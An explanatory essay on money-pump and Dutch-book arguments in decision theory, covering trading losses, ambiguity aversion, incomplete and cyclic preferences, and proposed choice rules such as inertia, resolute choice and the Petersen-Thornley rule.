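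The individuals' portfolio lost 3.8 percentage points a year through trading, a loss equal to 2.2 per cent of Taiwan's gross domestic product, or 2.8 per cent of total personal income. Institutions gained 1.5 percentage points a year, and foreign institutions made nearly half of those profits. As a share of national output, the individuals' loss was more than two-fifths of what Jefferson's embargo cost the United States, though much of the money they lost went to other people in Taiwan.

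Brokers' commissions and taxes on trades made up about two-thirds of the loss, and an individual who had managed to trade only with other amateurs would still have paid them. Virtually all of the remaining losses came from aggressive orders, which are priced to go through at once by taking whatever offer is available. The Taiwanese institutions made money on the other side of these trades.

Barber and colleagues didn't measure whether these investors had inconsistent preferences. Many may have been overconfident, and others may have had good reasons to sell, such as a house to buy. But the losses show how much people can lose in a market where they face no one like the dean and can't see who is on the other side of their trades.

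### Trading less

Commissions and taxes depend on how much people trade, so trading less would save money that avoiding clever traders wouldn't. UC Davis' *Individuals Lose Playing the Market -- Institutions Win* reports that Barber advises long-term savers to buy and hold diversified investments, such as low-cost mutual funds, and to avoid frequent trading.

This is a partial withdrawal. The investor still owns shares and earns the return on them, but makes far fewer trades. Suppose the market returns 6 per cent a year and an active investor loses 3.8 percentage points of it, as the Taiwanese investors did on average. After thirty years, $10,000 would grow to about $57,400 for someone who never traded and about $19,200 for the active investor. If losses are proportional to trading, someone who traded a fifth as much as the active investor would have about $46,300, recovering about 70 per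 cent of the difference.

An index fund, which holds all the shares in a market in proportion to their value, also reduces adverse selection. A buyer who picks individual shares tends to get the ones that better-informed people want to sell. An index fund gets the good shares along with the bad, so better-informed sellers have less of an advantage over it.

But owning the fund isn't enough if the investor keeps moving in and out of it. Elm Wealth point out that Mr X can lose his money even if the asset he trades has a positive expected return. He also needs to hold it, and an agent whose preferences change may not. Someone might buy an index fund on Monday, intending to keep it for thirty years, and sell it on Friday after prices fall. A naive agent will overestimate how likely it is to stick to a buy-and-hold plan.

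The agent also can't count on learning from its losses. Suppose luck alone typically makes an active investor's results differ from the market's by 15 percentage points a year. A shortfall of 3.8 points a year would then take about sixty years of records to distinguish clearly from chance. The investor would do better to decide in advance how often to trade than to wait until the losses are obvious.

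Trading less works well for shares because most of the return comes from owning them, and a shareholder can earn dividends for years without trading. That isn't true of every market. The candidate in the earlier example can't earn another university's salary without accepting its offer. They received one random offer a year and lost an average of $10 on each through cyclic choices. If they considered only one offer in five, the loss would fall to $2 a year, but they would also miss four out of five of the offers that were really worth taking.

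## What happens if the agent trades only when the case is clear?

An agent could trade when the case is clear and skip only the doubtful offers. This wouldn't have helped the candidate in the dean's office, whose cyclic preferences made them clearly prefer each new contract to the one they gave up. This policy suits agents who can't settle on a preference, often because they don't know the odds.

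### Not knowing the odds

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, imagine a patient choosing between three procedures, each of which will either cure them or kill them. Doctors have studied one in depth, and its chance of success is exactly 50 per cent. The other two are new, and all anyone knows about their chances is that exactly one of them would work for this patient. A patient who prefers the well-studied procedure to either new one is ambiguity-averse, meaning they would rather not depend on events whose probabilities the evidence doesn't settle.

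No ordinary assignment of probabilities fits this preference. The chances of the two new procedures add up to 100 per cent, so one of them must be at least as good as the familiar procedure. Economists often model such a patient with a range of probabilities for each new procedure, such as 40 to 60 per cent, instead of a single number.

### Keeping what you have

*Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002) builds a theory of choice on such ranges. "Knightian" refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't. In this theory, an agent prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected value on every probability the agent takes seriously. When an option is better on some of these probabilities and worse on others, the agent prefers neither option, so its preferences are incomplete. Bewley adds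 a rule of inertia, under which the agent keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative.

Bewley thinks this helps explain why people seldom bet with each other. In the standard theory, two people who disagree about the chance of a recession should both be glad to bet on it at odds between their estimates. In Bewley's theory, each person takes a range of probabilities seriously, and they bet only if their ranges don't overlap. If one puts the chance at 30 to 50 per cent and the other at 40 to 60 per cent, they don't bet.

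According to Bewley, inertia also blocks the money pump for incomplete preferences. That pump requires an agent to swap its apple for an orange without preferring the orange, and an agent with inertia keeps the apple. A longer series of swaps fails too, because each swap the agent accepts raises the expected value of its holdings under every probability in its range. It therefore can't end up with its original holdings minus a fee.

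This protection lasts only as long as the range stays the same. Suppose that on Monday an agent thinks a ticket has a 40 to 60 per cent chance of paying $100, and buys it for $39. By Friday its mood has changed and, with no new evidence, it puts the chance at 20 to 35 per cent, so it sells the ticket back for $36. Each trade was a clear improvement by the agent's estimate at the time, but together they cost it $3.

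The status quo also isn't always obvious for someone who plans ahead, so Bewley gives three versions of the rule. He presents inertia as consistent with rationality but not required by it. Sometimes a seller can choose the status quo. Suppose a gym charges $80 a month or $10 a visit, and a woman expects to go between four and ten times a month. The monthly contract isn't clearly better, so she pays by the visit. But if the gym gives her a free month that turns into a contract unless she cancels, paying by the visit isn't clearly better either, so she keeps the contract.

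### A range of prices with no trade

Suppose an agent can buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if some event happens. The agent has no other stake in the event and takes seriously every probability from 0.4 to 0.6 for it. The agent can also sell short, meaning it sells a ticket it doesn't own and later pays the buyer whatever the ticket turns out to be worth.

| Price | Expected gain from buying | Expected gain from selling short | What the agent does |
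|---|---|---|---|
| $35 | $5 to $25 | −$25 to −$5 | Buys |
| $50 | −$10 to $10 | −$10 to $10 | Nothing |
| $65 | −$25 to −$5 | $5 to $25 | Sells short |

The agent buys below $40, sells short above $60, and does nothing in between. An agent who thought the probability was exactly 0.5 and didn't mind risk would buy below $50 and sell above it. Dow and Werlang (1988), in *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio*, identified this no-trade range and showed that it widens as the agent becomes more averse to uncertainty.

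Unlike an agent that follows Bewley's rule, theirs has complete preferences and in effect judges every option by its worst expected value. Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009) explain in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang* that the agent buys when the price is below the asset's worst expected value and sells short when the price is above its best. In the ticket example, the agent acts as if the event and its opposite each had a weight of 0.4. These weights add up to 0.2 less than 1, and multiplying that gap by $100 gives the $20 width of the range. Chateauneuf and Ventura prove that agents of this kind have such a range exactly when the weights of an event and its opposite never add up to more than 1 and they don't enjoy risk for its own sake.

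A worst-case agent and an agent with inertia behave differently once they have something at stake. Mukerji and Tallon (2001), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Incompleteness of Financial Markets*, describe a shopkeeper in Detroit whose income depends on the car industry. Suppose she will lose $100 if car sales fall, and she puts the chance of this at 40 to 60 per cent. She can buy a ticket that pays $100 if sales fall, which would leave its price as her only loss. If she goes by the worst case, she expects to lose $60 without the ticket, so she will pay up to $60 for it. If she follows Bewley's rule, she won't pay more than $40, because above that price the ticket is a bad buy at some of the probabilities she considers possible. At a price between $40 and $60, she therefore keeps a risk that a worst-case agent would insure against, just because she already has it.

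Worst-case agents may therefore still trade with one another. Mukerji and Tallon point out that they still share risks when they can insure each other directly against changes in income. But the shopkeeper probably won't find anyone selling a ticket on car sales. She would have to sell short the shares of car firms, whose prices also depend on events peculiar to each firm. If the odds of those events are ambiguous enough, the lowest price at which anybody will sell short can exceed the highest price anybody will pay, and trade stops. Spreading the trade over many firms doesn't solve the problem. With a thousand different tickets like the one in the table, luck would nearly cancel out, but the agent still wouldn't know whether the average payout was closer to $40 or $60.

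An agent can have a gap between its buying and selling prices without being ambiguity averse. *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* (1997) derives such a gap for people who maximise expected utility with ordinary probabilities, when each side has private information. They have the same worry as the buyer who offered only $95 for a share worth $100 on average. An agent that refuses to trade between $40 and $60 for this reason might trade at $50 with someone it knew to be uninformed.

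### Turning down a sure $5

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, shows how this caution can leave an agent worse off. He offers an agent two bets, one straight after the other, on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. The agent knows in advance about both bets, cares only about money, and won't change its opinion about H between them. Elga supposes that it assigns H a range of probabilities, from 10 to 80 per cent.

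| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Neither bet on its own is good on every probability, so an agent that accepts only clear improvements turns down A and then B. If it had accepted both, it would have made $5 whatever the weather. Elga thinks a rational agent must take at least one of the bets, though not necessarily both, since someone confident of rain might prefer B alone.

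Taking Bet B is the same as paying $10 for a ticket that pays $25 if H is true, and taking Bet A is the same as selling that ticket short for $15. For a ticket that pays $100, the prices would be $40 and $60, the ends of the no-trade range in the earlier example. An agent with that range would expect at worst to break even on each of Elga's bets. But if Elga cut the prizes from $15 to $14, the agent would refuse both bets and miss the sure $4 from taking them together.

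If the trader offered both bets as a package, the agent would see a guaranteed $5 and take it. It misses the money because it judges each bet separately.

### Planning for both bets

Elga argues against the view that a perfectly rational agent can have a range of probabilities, and defenders of that view have several possible replies. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted that an agent may rationally refuse both bets, because he thought the agent need not use the same probability in both decisions. Elga finds this implausible but admits that he has no further argument against it.

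The agent could also bet as if the probability were the midpoint of its range. With a midpoint of 45 per cent, it would accept both bets. But the agent used a range because the evidence didn't justify an exact probability, and this rule requires it to bet using one anyway.

Alternatively, the range could narrow as the agent acts. An agent that refused Bet A would then put the chance of rain at 60 to 80 per cent and accept Bet B. Elga objects that, on this view, choosing a rain poncho over a suede jacket would also make the agent more confident of rain, although its choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

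The agent could instead keep its range, plan to accept Bet B if it refuses Bet A, and follow through. Elga compares two occasions on which an agent called Sally considers Bet B, one after she has refused Bet A and one when she was never offered it. She cares only about money, and she stands to gain or lose the same amounts both times. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to accept Bet B on one occasion and let her refuse it on the other. He gives the same answer to those who say that each refusal is rational but refusing both bets isn't.

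Sally's two occasions are alike only because she refused Bet A. If she had accepted it, she would be facing a possible $10 loss, and Bet B would turn that into a certain gain of $5. This matters to an agent that judges its whole position by the worst case. Such an agent can work backwards:

- If it accepts A, its worst expected value is −$5 with A alone and $5 with both bets, so it will accept B.
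- If it refuses A, its worst expected value is −$7.50 with B alone and nothing without it, so it will refuse B.
- Accepting A therefore leads to $5 and refusing A leads to nothing, so it accepts A.

Elga had counted this worst-case rule among those that permit refusing both bets. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he withdrew the claim and credited Sahlin and Weirich with independently explaining why it was wrong. Bradley and Steele go further in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), arguing that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks Elga's argument falls short.

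Looking ahead doesn't help an agent that applies inertia one step at a time. Suppose it already has Bet A. Adding Bet B would still lower its expected value by $7.50 if the chance of rain were 10 per cent, so it would refuse B. Because it foresees this and doesn't want A alone, it refuses A too.

In another of Bewley's versions, the agent chooses a whole programme of actions at the outset, and it may not choose a programme if another is better on every probability. An agent that knew about both bets would have to reject the programme of refusing both, since accepting both is $5 better on every probability. This solves the problem if the agent carries out its programme. But when Bet B arrives, accepting it isn't a clear improvement on holding A alone, so the agent needs some other reason to accept it.

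### Is missing a gain as bad as taking a loss?

An agent that refuses both bets ends up $5 worse off than it could have been, just like an agent that accepts a Dutch book with a sure loss of $5. But it hasn't paid for anything it could have kept for free, so by Gustafsson's standard it hasn't shown the kind of irrationality that money-pump arguments are meant to reveal.

Nobody has a motive to offer a pair of bets like Elga's either. A trader who offers both loses $5 for certain if the agent accepts, and makes nothing if it refuses. The opportunity would usually arise by accident, when one trader is selling a ticket for less than another will pay. An agent that only misses gains also can't be bankrupted, whereas the dean can go on collecting until the candidate's salary is gone.

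The total loss can still be the same. Someone who misses a sure $5 every month for thirty years is $1,800 worse off, and so is someone who pays the dean $5 a month for that long.

Whether the $5 counts as a missed gain or a loss also depends on where the agent starts. Suppose it already holds both bets, which together guarantee it $5, and a trader offers to take them back one at a time, paying nothing. Giving up either bet isn't better on every probability, so an agent with inertia keeps both, though it would have refused both if it had started with neither. An agent without inertia might consider it optional to give up each bet, give up both, and lose the $5 it already had. Inertia therefore protects what the agent has, though it also makes the agent slow to gain more.

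### Paying not to hear the news

A worst-case agent with foresight collects Elga's $5, but a trader can still take money from it. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and drawn a ball from an urn, and only a referee has seen the results. The agent believes that between 40 and 60 per cent of the balls are red and the rest are black. It owes the trader $1 and owns a ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. The heads ticket is worth $50 to the agent, while a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is red would be worth only $40.

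The trader explains the rules in advance. The agent can pay him another $1 now, keep the heads ticket and stop trading, which leaves it $2 down in total. If it doesn't pay, the referee will announce whether the results match, meaning either heads and red or tails and black. The agent can then swap its heads ticket for the red one, and if it does, the trader will cancel the $1 debt.

If the results match, the two tickets pay the same, so the agent swaps to clear the debt. If they don't match, heads means that the ball is black, so the coin is now as ambiguous as the urn, with a chance of heads between 40 and 60 per cent. The heads ticket and the red ticket are each worth $40 at worst, so the agent again swaps to clear the debt.

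The agent can foresee all this. If it doesn't pay, it will end up with the red ticket, which it currently values at $40. If it pays, it will have the heads ticket and be $2 down, which it values at $48. So it pays the extra dollar, although it could have kept the heads ticket without paying by turning down both offers. It would pay almost $9 if the trader asked.

This example assumes that the agent updates each probability in its range in the usual way, but Elga and Gustafsson's proof covers any agent with complete and transitive preferences that would rather bet on heads than on red, and would rather bet on tails than on black. The trader chooses the tickets according to what the agent would prefer after hearing that the results don't match. If it would no longer prefer the heads ticket to the red one, the trader can use those two, because the agent's preference for heads will disappear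 whatever the referee says. If it would still prefer heads, the trader uses the tails and black tickets instead. When the results don't match, black pays exactly when heads does and tails exactly when red does, so the agent will prefer black to tails. When they match, it will be indifferent between the two. The agent therefore loses its original preference for tails in both cases.

Earlier arguments of this type relied on agents that choose naively, on a stronger form of backward induction or on more restrictive assumptions about preferences. Elga and Gustafsson need less:

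- The agent's preferences must stay complete and transitive after it hears the news.
- It must ignore what a ticket would have paid in cases that the news has ruled out. For example, if it learns that the winning lottery number is 5 or 18, it should compare tickets only on those two numbers.
- It must be willing to pay at least a little to avoid ambiguity, so an agent that uses ambiguity only to break ties doesn't count.
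- It must predict its own choices, but it needn't assume that it would choose rationally after a mistake, since paying ends the dealings, as in the Upfront Money Pump.

They also describe a variant for naive or myopic agents. Their targets include the worst-case rule, the theory behind Dow and Werlang's result, and models in which agents assign probabilities to probabilities. They think the argument would also apply to theories not yet proposed, provided the agents meet these conditions. But they accept that calling such agents irrational would still require answering the objections to inferring irrationality from exploitation, and showing that suitable preferences without ambiguity sensitivity are safe.

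Bewley's agent isn't a target, because its preferences are incomplete. It also avoids paying in the example. If it declines to pay and the results match, it swaps tickets and clears its debt. If they don't match, the swap changes its expected wealth by anything from −$19 to +$21, so it keeps the heads ticket. Either way, it ends up at least as well off as it started, so it has no reason to pay the dollar. The same agent missed Elga's $5 when it applied inertia one step at a time.

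If leaving were free, the worst-case agent could avoid the loss by leaving before the referee speaks. It would keep the heads ticket and its $1 debt, together worth $49. But the trader charges the agent to leave, as with the dean's first $20. Elga notes in his errata that worst-case agents will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information, which is strange for someone unsure of the odds.

### Bringing cautious traders back

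Someone who stays out of a market because the odds are unclear may return if a rule limits how badly things can go. In *Ambiguity and Nonparticipation*, Easley and O'Hara (2009) model a market in which some traders rationally stay out to avoid ambiguity. Their absence affects the extra return that investors earn for taking risks. Easley and O'Hara show that regulation, particularly regulation that deals with unlikely events, can moderate the effects of ambiguity.

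An example shows why unlikely events matter so much. Suppose a share costs $100 and will be worth $110 in a normal year or $50 in a collapse. One trader puts the chance of a collapse at exactly 5 per cent. A more cautious trader thinks it could be anything up to 20 per cent and judges the share by its lowest expected value across that range. Regulators then guarantee that investors will get back at least $70.

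| Trader | Chance of collapse | Value without the guarantee | Value with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the odds | 5% | $107 | $108 |
| Goes by the worst case | 0% to 20% | $98 | $102 |

The guarantee raises the share's value by only $1 for the trader who thinks a collapse is unlikely, but by $4 for the cautious trader, who now buys. The regulators could also have brought her back to the market by making collapses rarer. If she were convinced the chance was at most 10 per cent, the share would be worth $104 to her without any guarantee.

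Someone has to pay for the guarantee, which costs an average of $1 a share if the chance of a collapse is 5 per cent and $4 if it is 20 per cent. The cautious trader was missing a good investment at $100 if the lower figure is correct, but she was right to stay out if the higher one is. The regulators may not know the odds any better than she does.

Easley and O'Hara (2010), in *Microstructure and Ambiguity*, apply the same idea to the design of stock exchanges. In their model, sophisticated traders maximise expected utility and have accurate expectations. Unsophisticated traders are also rational, but face ambiguity about what they would get from taking part. Easley and O'Hara show that exchanges can draw these traders in by arranging trading to reduce the ambiguity, which makes shares easier to buy and sell and increases the volume of trade.

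An exchange benefits from the volume newcomers bring, even if they trade too much. Most of what the individual investors in Taiwan lost by trading went to commissions and taxes, which clearer odds wouldn't have removed.

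## Can a rule about plans or past choices make trading safe?

An agent can also keep its preferences and its access to the market, and change only how it decides. It might stick to a plan made in advance, or refuse to go back on earlier choices. The dean can't charge for these remedies, because the agent doesn't need his cooperation.

### Sticking to a plan

In the upfront pump, the candidate pays the dean $20 to keep contract A because they know they wouldn't turn down both B and C. If they were sure they would refuse C, the last offer, they would also refuse B, because they prefer A to B and refusing would leave them with A. They could then keep A without paying. The only temptation they would have to resist is C, which pays $1,000 a year more than A.

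The philosopher Edward McClennen thought that a rational agent could resist it through what he called resolute choice. The agent adopts a plan and carries it out, even at points where it would choose differently without one. For example, the candidate decides in the morning to end the day with A, and turns down all three offers.

Resoluteness doesn't determine which contract the candidate should aim for, since for each one there is another they prefer. For such choices, Gustafsson discusses a rule that excludes an option only if the agent prefers some available alternative both to that option and to everything they like less than that option. Under this rule the candidate may aim for A, B or C, but not for A minus $20.

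Whether resolute choice is rational depends on why the candidate refuses C. Gustafsson finds six versions in the literature and rejects them all as answers to the money pump. In the simplest, the candidate refuses C while still preferring it. Gustafsson objects that this preference already takes account of everything the candidate cares about, so refusing C goes against their overall judgement. A defender can reply that sticking to the plan lets the candidate keep A for free instead of paying $20. Gustafsson grants that this may be a good reason to adopt the plan in the morning. But by the third offer, the candidate is choosing between A and C, and they prefer C.

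*Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz 2014) describes a better reply from McClennen. He justified following a plan as a reasonable compromise that benefits all of the agent's earlier and later selves, and didn't think that merely making a plan obliges anyone to follow it. The candidate's case fits, because at every offer they prefer A for free to A for $20. But the self who faces C has to give something up for a bargain whose benefits have already come. Whether it should do so depends on whether one judges each choice separately or as part of a policy. Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but he argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because its demands on action are local rather than global.

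The case for refusing C is stronger if the candidate expects to meet more deans. If they give in once, they may not trust themselves to follow their next plan, and so go back to paying. That risk might not outweigh a better contract when the price is $20 a year, but it would in the ruinous version, where the dean charges more than a million dollars. On Gustafsson's account, though, this future harm belongs in the description of C. A candidate who refuses C because of it no longer prefers C, and so isn't being resolute.

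### Wanting to keep to the plan

In another version, the candidate decides on A and from then on prefers it to B and C, so neither tempts them. Gustafsson replies that if an agent has to adopt different preferences to avoid a loss, the pump has shown that something was wrong with the old ones. That is a good answer to a philosopher who defends cyclic preferences, but it needn't bother a candidate who just wants to keep their money. In practice, though, people usually can't change what they want by deciding to. Gustafsson also treats the change as an extra option that may have a cost, like the priced exits discussed earlier. If changing their preferences costs the candidate more than $20, they will pay the dean instead.

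A candidate might instead care about the plan for its own sake, and so prefer "A, as planned" to "C, breaking the plan". Gustafsson asks why anyone would still care about the plan by the third offer. The reasons for making it no longer apply, and he doesn't think that a past decision is itself a reason to act. He admits that his view restricts what people may rationally want, which a purely formal theory of choice doesn't do. Many people do dislike breaking their own resolutions, and this protects them whether or not the dislike is rational.

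Hating to be money-pumped gives less protection. Suppose the candidate refuses on principle to pay the dean for something they already have. After that refusal, he can no longer pump them, so the principle doesn't apply to his later offers. They therefore take B. If they would have paid up to $100 to have A instead of B, refusing to pay $20 leaves them $80 worse off by that comparison.

### Avoiding the first step

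Under a policy called self-regulation, the agent avoids a step now if its own later choices could lead from there to a result it would never have picked from the full list of possible results. This way, it doesn't have to resist anything later. The candidate would never have picked A with $20 missing, so they refuse to pay the dean. They then take B and lose no money.

Gustafsson's main objection is that this doesn't answer the argument for paying. The candidate can see that refusing leads to B, and they prefer A at $20 to B. The philosopher Arif Ahmed replied that, even so, agents who regulate themselves this way avoid exploitation. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are irrational. It matters a great deal to an agent that wants to trade safely, but Gustafsson also describes a money pump that works on agents who regulate themselves this way.

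Suppose the university will assign the candidate one of the three contracts at random, with equal chances. Before the draw, the dean asks for $20 to leave the result alone. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer to swap their contract after the draw for $40. As before, whichever contract they draw, the candidate prefers the one offered in exchange, even after paying.

| Contract drawn | Swap offered if they refused to pay | Result of paying before the draw | Result of refusing |
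|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | A, $20 poorer | C, $40 poorer |
| B | A | B, $20 poorer | A, $40 poorer |
| C | B | C, $20 poorer | B, $40 poorer |

They will accept the swap whichever contract they draw. So before the draw, they face an equal chance of each contract whether or not they pay, but they will end up $40 poorer if they refuse and only $20 poorer if they pay. They therefore pay, although they could have had the draw for free by refusing every offer.

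Self-regulation doesn't help here. Each of the two available steps leads to a result the candidate would not have picked from the full list, because the list includes the draw without any charge. A resolute candidate could escape by planning to refuse the swap, but would then have to turn down a contract they preferred to the one they had drawn, whichever it was.

### Deciding on everything at once

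Rabinowicz thinks that Dutch books and money pumps work only on a disunified agent, meaning one that decides on each offer separately. The bettor who mispriced the horse race, for instance, would never accept all three bets in a single decision. They might still take two of them, which wouldn't guarantee a loss.

Bets made on different days are harder to combine. The woman who feared becoming too sceptical had two bets to consider today and one tomorrow. Rabinowicz points out in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books* that deciding on today's two bets jointly doesn't help her if she leaves tomorrow's until tomorrow. She would have to settle all three now, and still accept that decision tomorrow if she had become too sceptical.

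Rabinowicz gives two reasons why people can't always do this. First, packages are complicated. An agent with ten offers to accept or refuse has 1,024 combinations to consider, and one with twenty has more than a million. Second, an agent's self-control may not reach far enough into the future. He also distinguishes between a plan, which covers only the steps the agent intends to take, and a strategy, which also covers what it will do if it strays from them. An agent that doubts its willpower should choose a strategy, but that gives it even more to work out in advance.

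Rabinowicz therefore reads these arguments as conditional advice. Agents that want to be able to decide things one at a time should have consistent preferences and beliefs, which limit how much they can lose by deciding that way. The advice is most compelling for decisions spread over time, since those are the hardest to make together. The philosopher Isaac Levi held almost the opposite view, that arguments from a series of offers over time have no force.

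An agent can sometimes get the benefit of a joint decision without much effort. The candidate could ask to see all the dean's offers before responding to any of them, and ask for the whole day's trades to be put in a single contract. An honest employer would lose little by agreeing, but the dean would lose his profit, since nobody would sign a contract to pay $20 to exchange A for A.

### When the agent can't compare

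Incomplete preferences are less dangerous than cyclic ones. A trader may get the agent that can't rank apples and oranges to swap its apple for an orange and then pay a cent to swap back, but the agent has no reason to accept or refuse either swap. Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump, where a "souring" is a slightly worse version of an option. If the agent decides each swap by tossing a coin, it has a one-in-four chance of paying a cent to get back the apple it started with.

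A single attempt may not be worth the trader's effort. But if he can keep making offers at no cost to himself, he will collect an average of one cent for every four offers, until the charges add up to enough for the agent to prefer one option to the other.

Caution would stop him. The first swap might lead to an apple with a cent missing, which is worse than the apple the agent has, and it can't lead to anything the agent prefers to that apple. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent would therefore refuse it. He then uses the same caution to build a pump that forces the agent to pay. The trader will make up to four offers, and will leave as soon as the agent accepts one:

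1. Keep the apple and pay 1 cent.
2. Keep the apple and pay 2 cents.
3. Swap the apple for an orange.
4. Swap the apple for an orange and pay 1 cent.

The agent again works backwards.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Possible results of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | Orange, 1¢ poorer | Apple | Either |
| Third | Orange | Apple, or orange and 1¢ poorer | Accept |
| Second | Apple, 2¢ poorer | Orange | Either |
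| First | Apple, 1¢ poorer | Orange, or apple and 2¢ poorer | Accept |

At the third offer, the agent would take the free orange, because refusing might leave it with an orange but one cent poorer. At the first offer, refusing might lead it to pay 2 cents. The other possible result of refusing is an orange, which is no better than having an apple and being one cent poorer. So the agent pays the cent at the first offer.

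### Remembering what it turned down

The philosophers Sami Petersen and Elliott Thornley have proposed a rule for agents with incomplete preferences. An agent that has turned down an option doesn't later choose anything it ranks strictly below that option. In the single-souring pump, an agent that swaps its apple for an orange has turned down a free apple. The rule forbids it from then paying one cent for an apple, so it keeps the orange.

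The rule also stops the four-offer pump. By the fourth offer, the agent has turned down a free orange, so it can't pay a cent for one and keeps its apple. By the second offer, it has turned down the apple at 1 cent, so it can't pay 2 cents for it. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to a free apple or a free orange. The agent refuses, because a free apple is better than an apple for a cent and a free orange is no worse.

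Under a similar policy, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to do something else. He accepts that such an agent never acts against its preferences, but he doesn't see what would be irrational about departing from the plan. At the fourth offer, an agent that can't rank an apple against an orange with a charge has no reason to avoid that orange, and the free orange it turned down is no longer available.

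The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that reasoning like this treats agents as if they had no memory. But Gustafsson's agent may remember everything; he thinks that only the options still open should affect whether a choice is rational. Thornley's defence of the rule doesn't depend on whether Gustafsson is right. Even if rationality permits the agent to take the orange and pay, it also permits the agent to keep the apple, and an agent that habitually does so can't lose money to the trader.

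If an agent's strict preferences are stable and transitive, the rule never makes it take the worse of two options that it can compare. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, and the rule forbids A because the agent earlier turned down something it prefers to A. The agent also prefers what it turned down to B, so the rule forbids B too.

But the rule may forbid every option. Suppose a tenant turns down a flat at $1,000 a month for another that she can't rank against it, and then the second flat falls through. The first now costs $1,010. The rule forbids her to take it, but it also forbids her to sleep in her car, which is worse still. The rule has to lapse in such cases. An agent that knew about all the offers in advance could avoid this problem by turning an option down only if the path it took instead led to at least one result that was no worse than that option.

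### What counts as the same option?

The agent has to remember what it refused, as well as what it accepted, for as long as a trader might come back. It can shorten the list by forgetting any option that was worse than another it refused. If it refused both a free apple and an apple for 1 cent, it only needs to remember the free one. But someone who has looked at hundreds of flats and jobs over the years would still have a lot to remember.

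It is also unclear when two options are the same. Read literally, the rule forbids someone who turned down a coffee for $2 yesterday from buying one for $2.10 today, which is absurd. Counting today's coffee as a new option avoids this, but it also lets a trader who waits a day between his two offers sell the agent its own apple back. The agent needs to group offers into episodes that are long enough to include both of the trader's offers but short enough to let it buy coffee, and the rule doesn't specify how long that is.

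Changing preferences cause more trouble. The worker who pays $5 on Monday to swap the late shift for the early one has turned down the chance to work late and pay nothing. On Friday she would gladly pay another $5 to switch back, but the rule forbids it. She keeps the $5 and has to get up at dawn for a shift she no longer wants.

The rule also gives cyclic preferences some protection, but with the same kind of drawback. In the dean's original scheme, the candidate pays $20 to swap A for C. The rule then forbids them to accept B, because they have turned down A and prefer it to B. They therefore pay only once, for a contract they preferred. The blog post *Against Dutch Book Arguments* suggests a looser rule, under which agents stop trading in something once they notice they are being pumped. A candidate who noticed only when the dean offered A again would already have paid $40. The stricter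 rule stops the trading sooner, but it makes the candidate keep C when they would rather have B.

The same post points out that deciding whether to swap is different from choosing between two new things, and that people reasonably hesitate to give up what they have. A strong enough bias towards the status quo could remove the cycle. Suppose each swap in the cycle is worth at most $100 to the candidate, and they refuse to move for a gain of less than $150. They never trade with the dean, but they also turn down an honest offer of a job worth $120 more to them.

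### Is the agent just completing its preferences?

An agent that has swapped its apple for an orange will refuse to pay one cent to swap back, as if it preferred the orange. The more options it turns down, the more trades it will refuse in this way. This could eventually make it behave like an agent with complete preferences, though that might take a very long time or never happen.

Until then, an observer can see the difference. Suppose the agent willingly swaps its apple for an orange, then declines to swap the orange for an apple and a cent. An agent indifferent between the two fruits would have accepted. The agent's choices also depend on the order of offers, which they wouldn't if its preferences were complete. If it had first turned down the orange and kept the apple, it would later refuse an orange with a charge, but not an apple with a charge.

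The rule also doesn't make the agent accept a good trade. Suppose the trader will offer an orange for the apple, and then an apple with a cent added for the orange. An agent that keeps its original apple misses a sure cent without breaking the rule, because it hasn't yet turned down the apple with the cent. To rule this out, the agent would have to compare whole plans at the start and count any plan it passes up as an option it has turned down. An agent that refuses the first of Elga's two bets on the weather would then have turned down a sure $5, so it may not refuse the second bet and end up with nothing.

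### Agents as committees

John Wentworth, like Thornley, is interested in whether advanced AI systems would behave as if they had complete preferences. He proposed treating an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have complete preferences and can each veto a trade. If one member prefers apples and another prefers oranges, the committee can't swap either fruit for the other, but both members will accept an extra cent. The veto has much the same effect as inertia under ambiguity, with each probability the agent takes seriously corresponding to a member.

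The committee is safe from the single-souring pump because the member who likes apples vetoes the first swap. But that member also vetoes the first swap when it would lead to an apple with a cent added, so the committee misses an outcome that everyone would prefer to the apple they have.

The later forum post *Why Not Subagents* argues that an agent that avoids such waste must end up maximising a utility function, since its members can recover lost gains by making contracts with each other. For example, suppose a coin toss will decide which of two trades a committee is offered tomorrow, and each member cares only about their own gain.

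| | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Heads: gain from the trade | +10 | −1 |
| Tails: gain from the trade | −1 | +10 |
| Average with vetoes | 0 | 0 |
| Average if both agree in advance to accept | +4.5 | +4.5 |

Because each member can veto a trade, the committee accepts neither one. Before the coin toss, both members would want to sign a contract to accept whichever trade comes up. The contract must be binding, because one member will want to veto the trade once the coin has landed.

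If the members agreed to accept every trade whose total gains exceeded its total losses, they would have settled how much one member's gain counts against another's loss. The committee could then rank any two options by adding up the members' gains and losses, so its preferences would be complete. A contract covering only tomorrow's trade would leave all other options as hard to compare as before.

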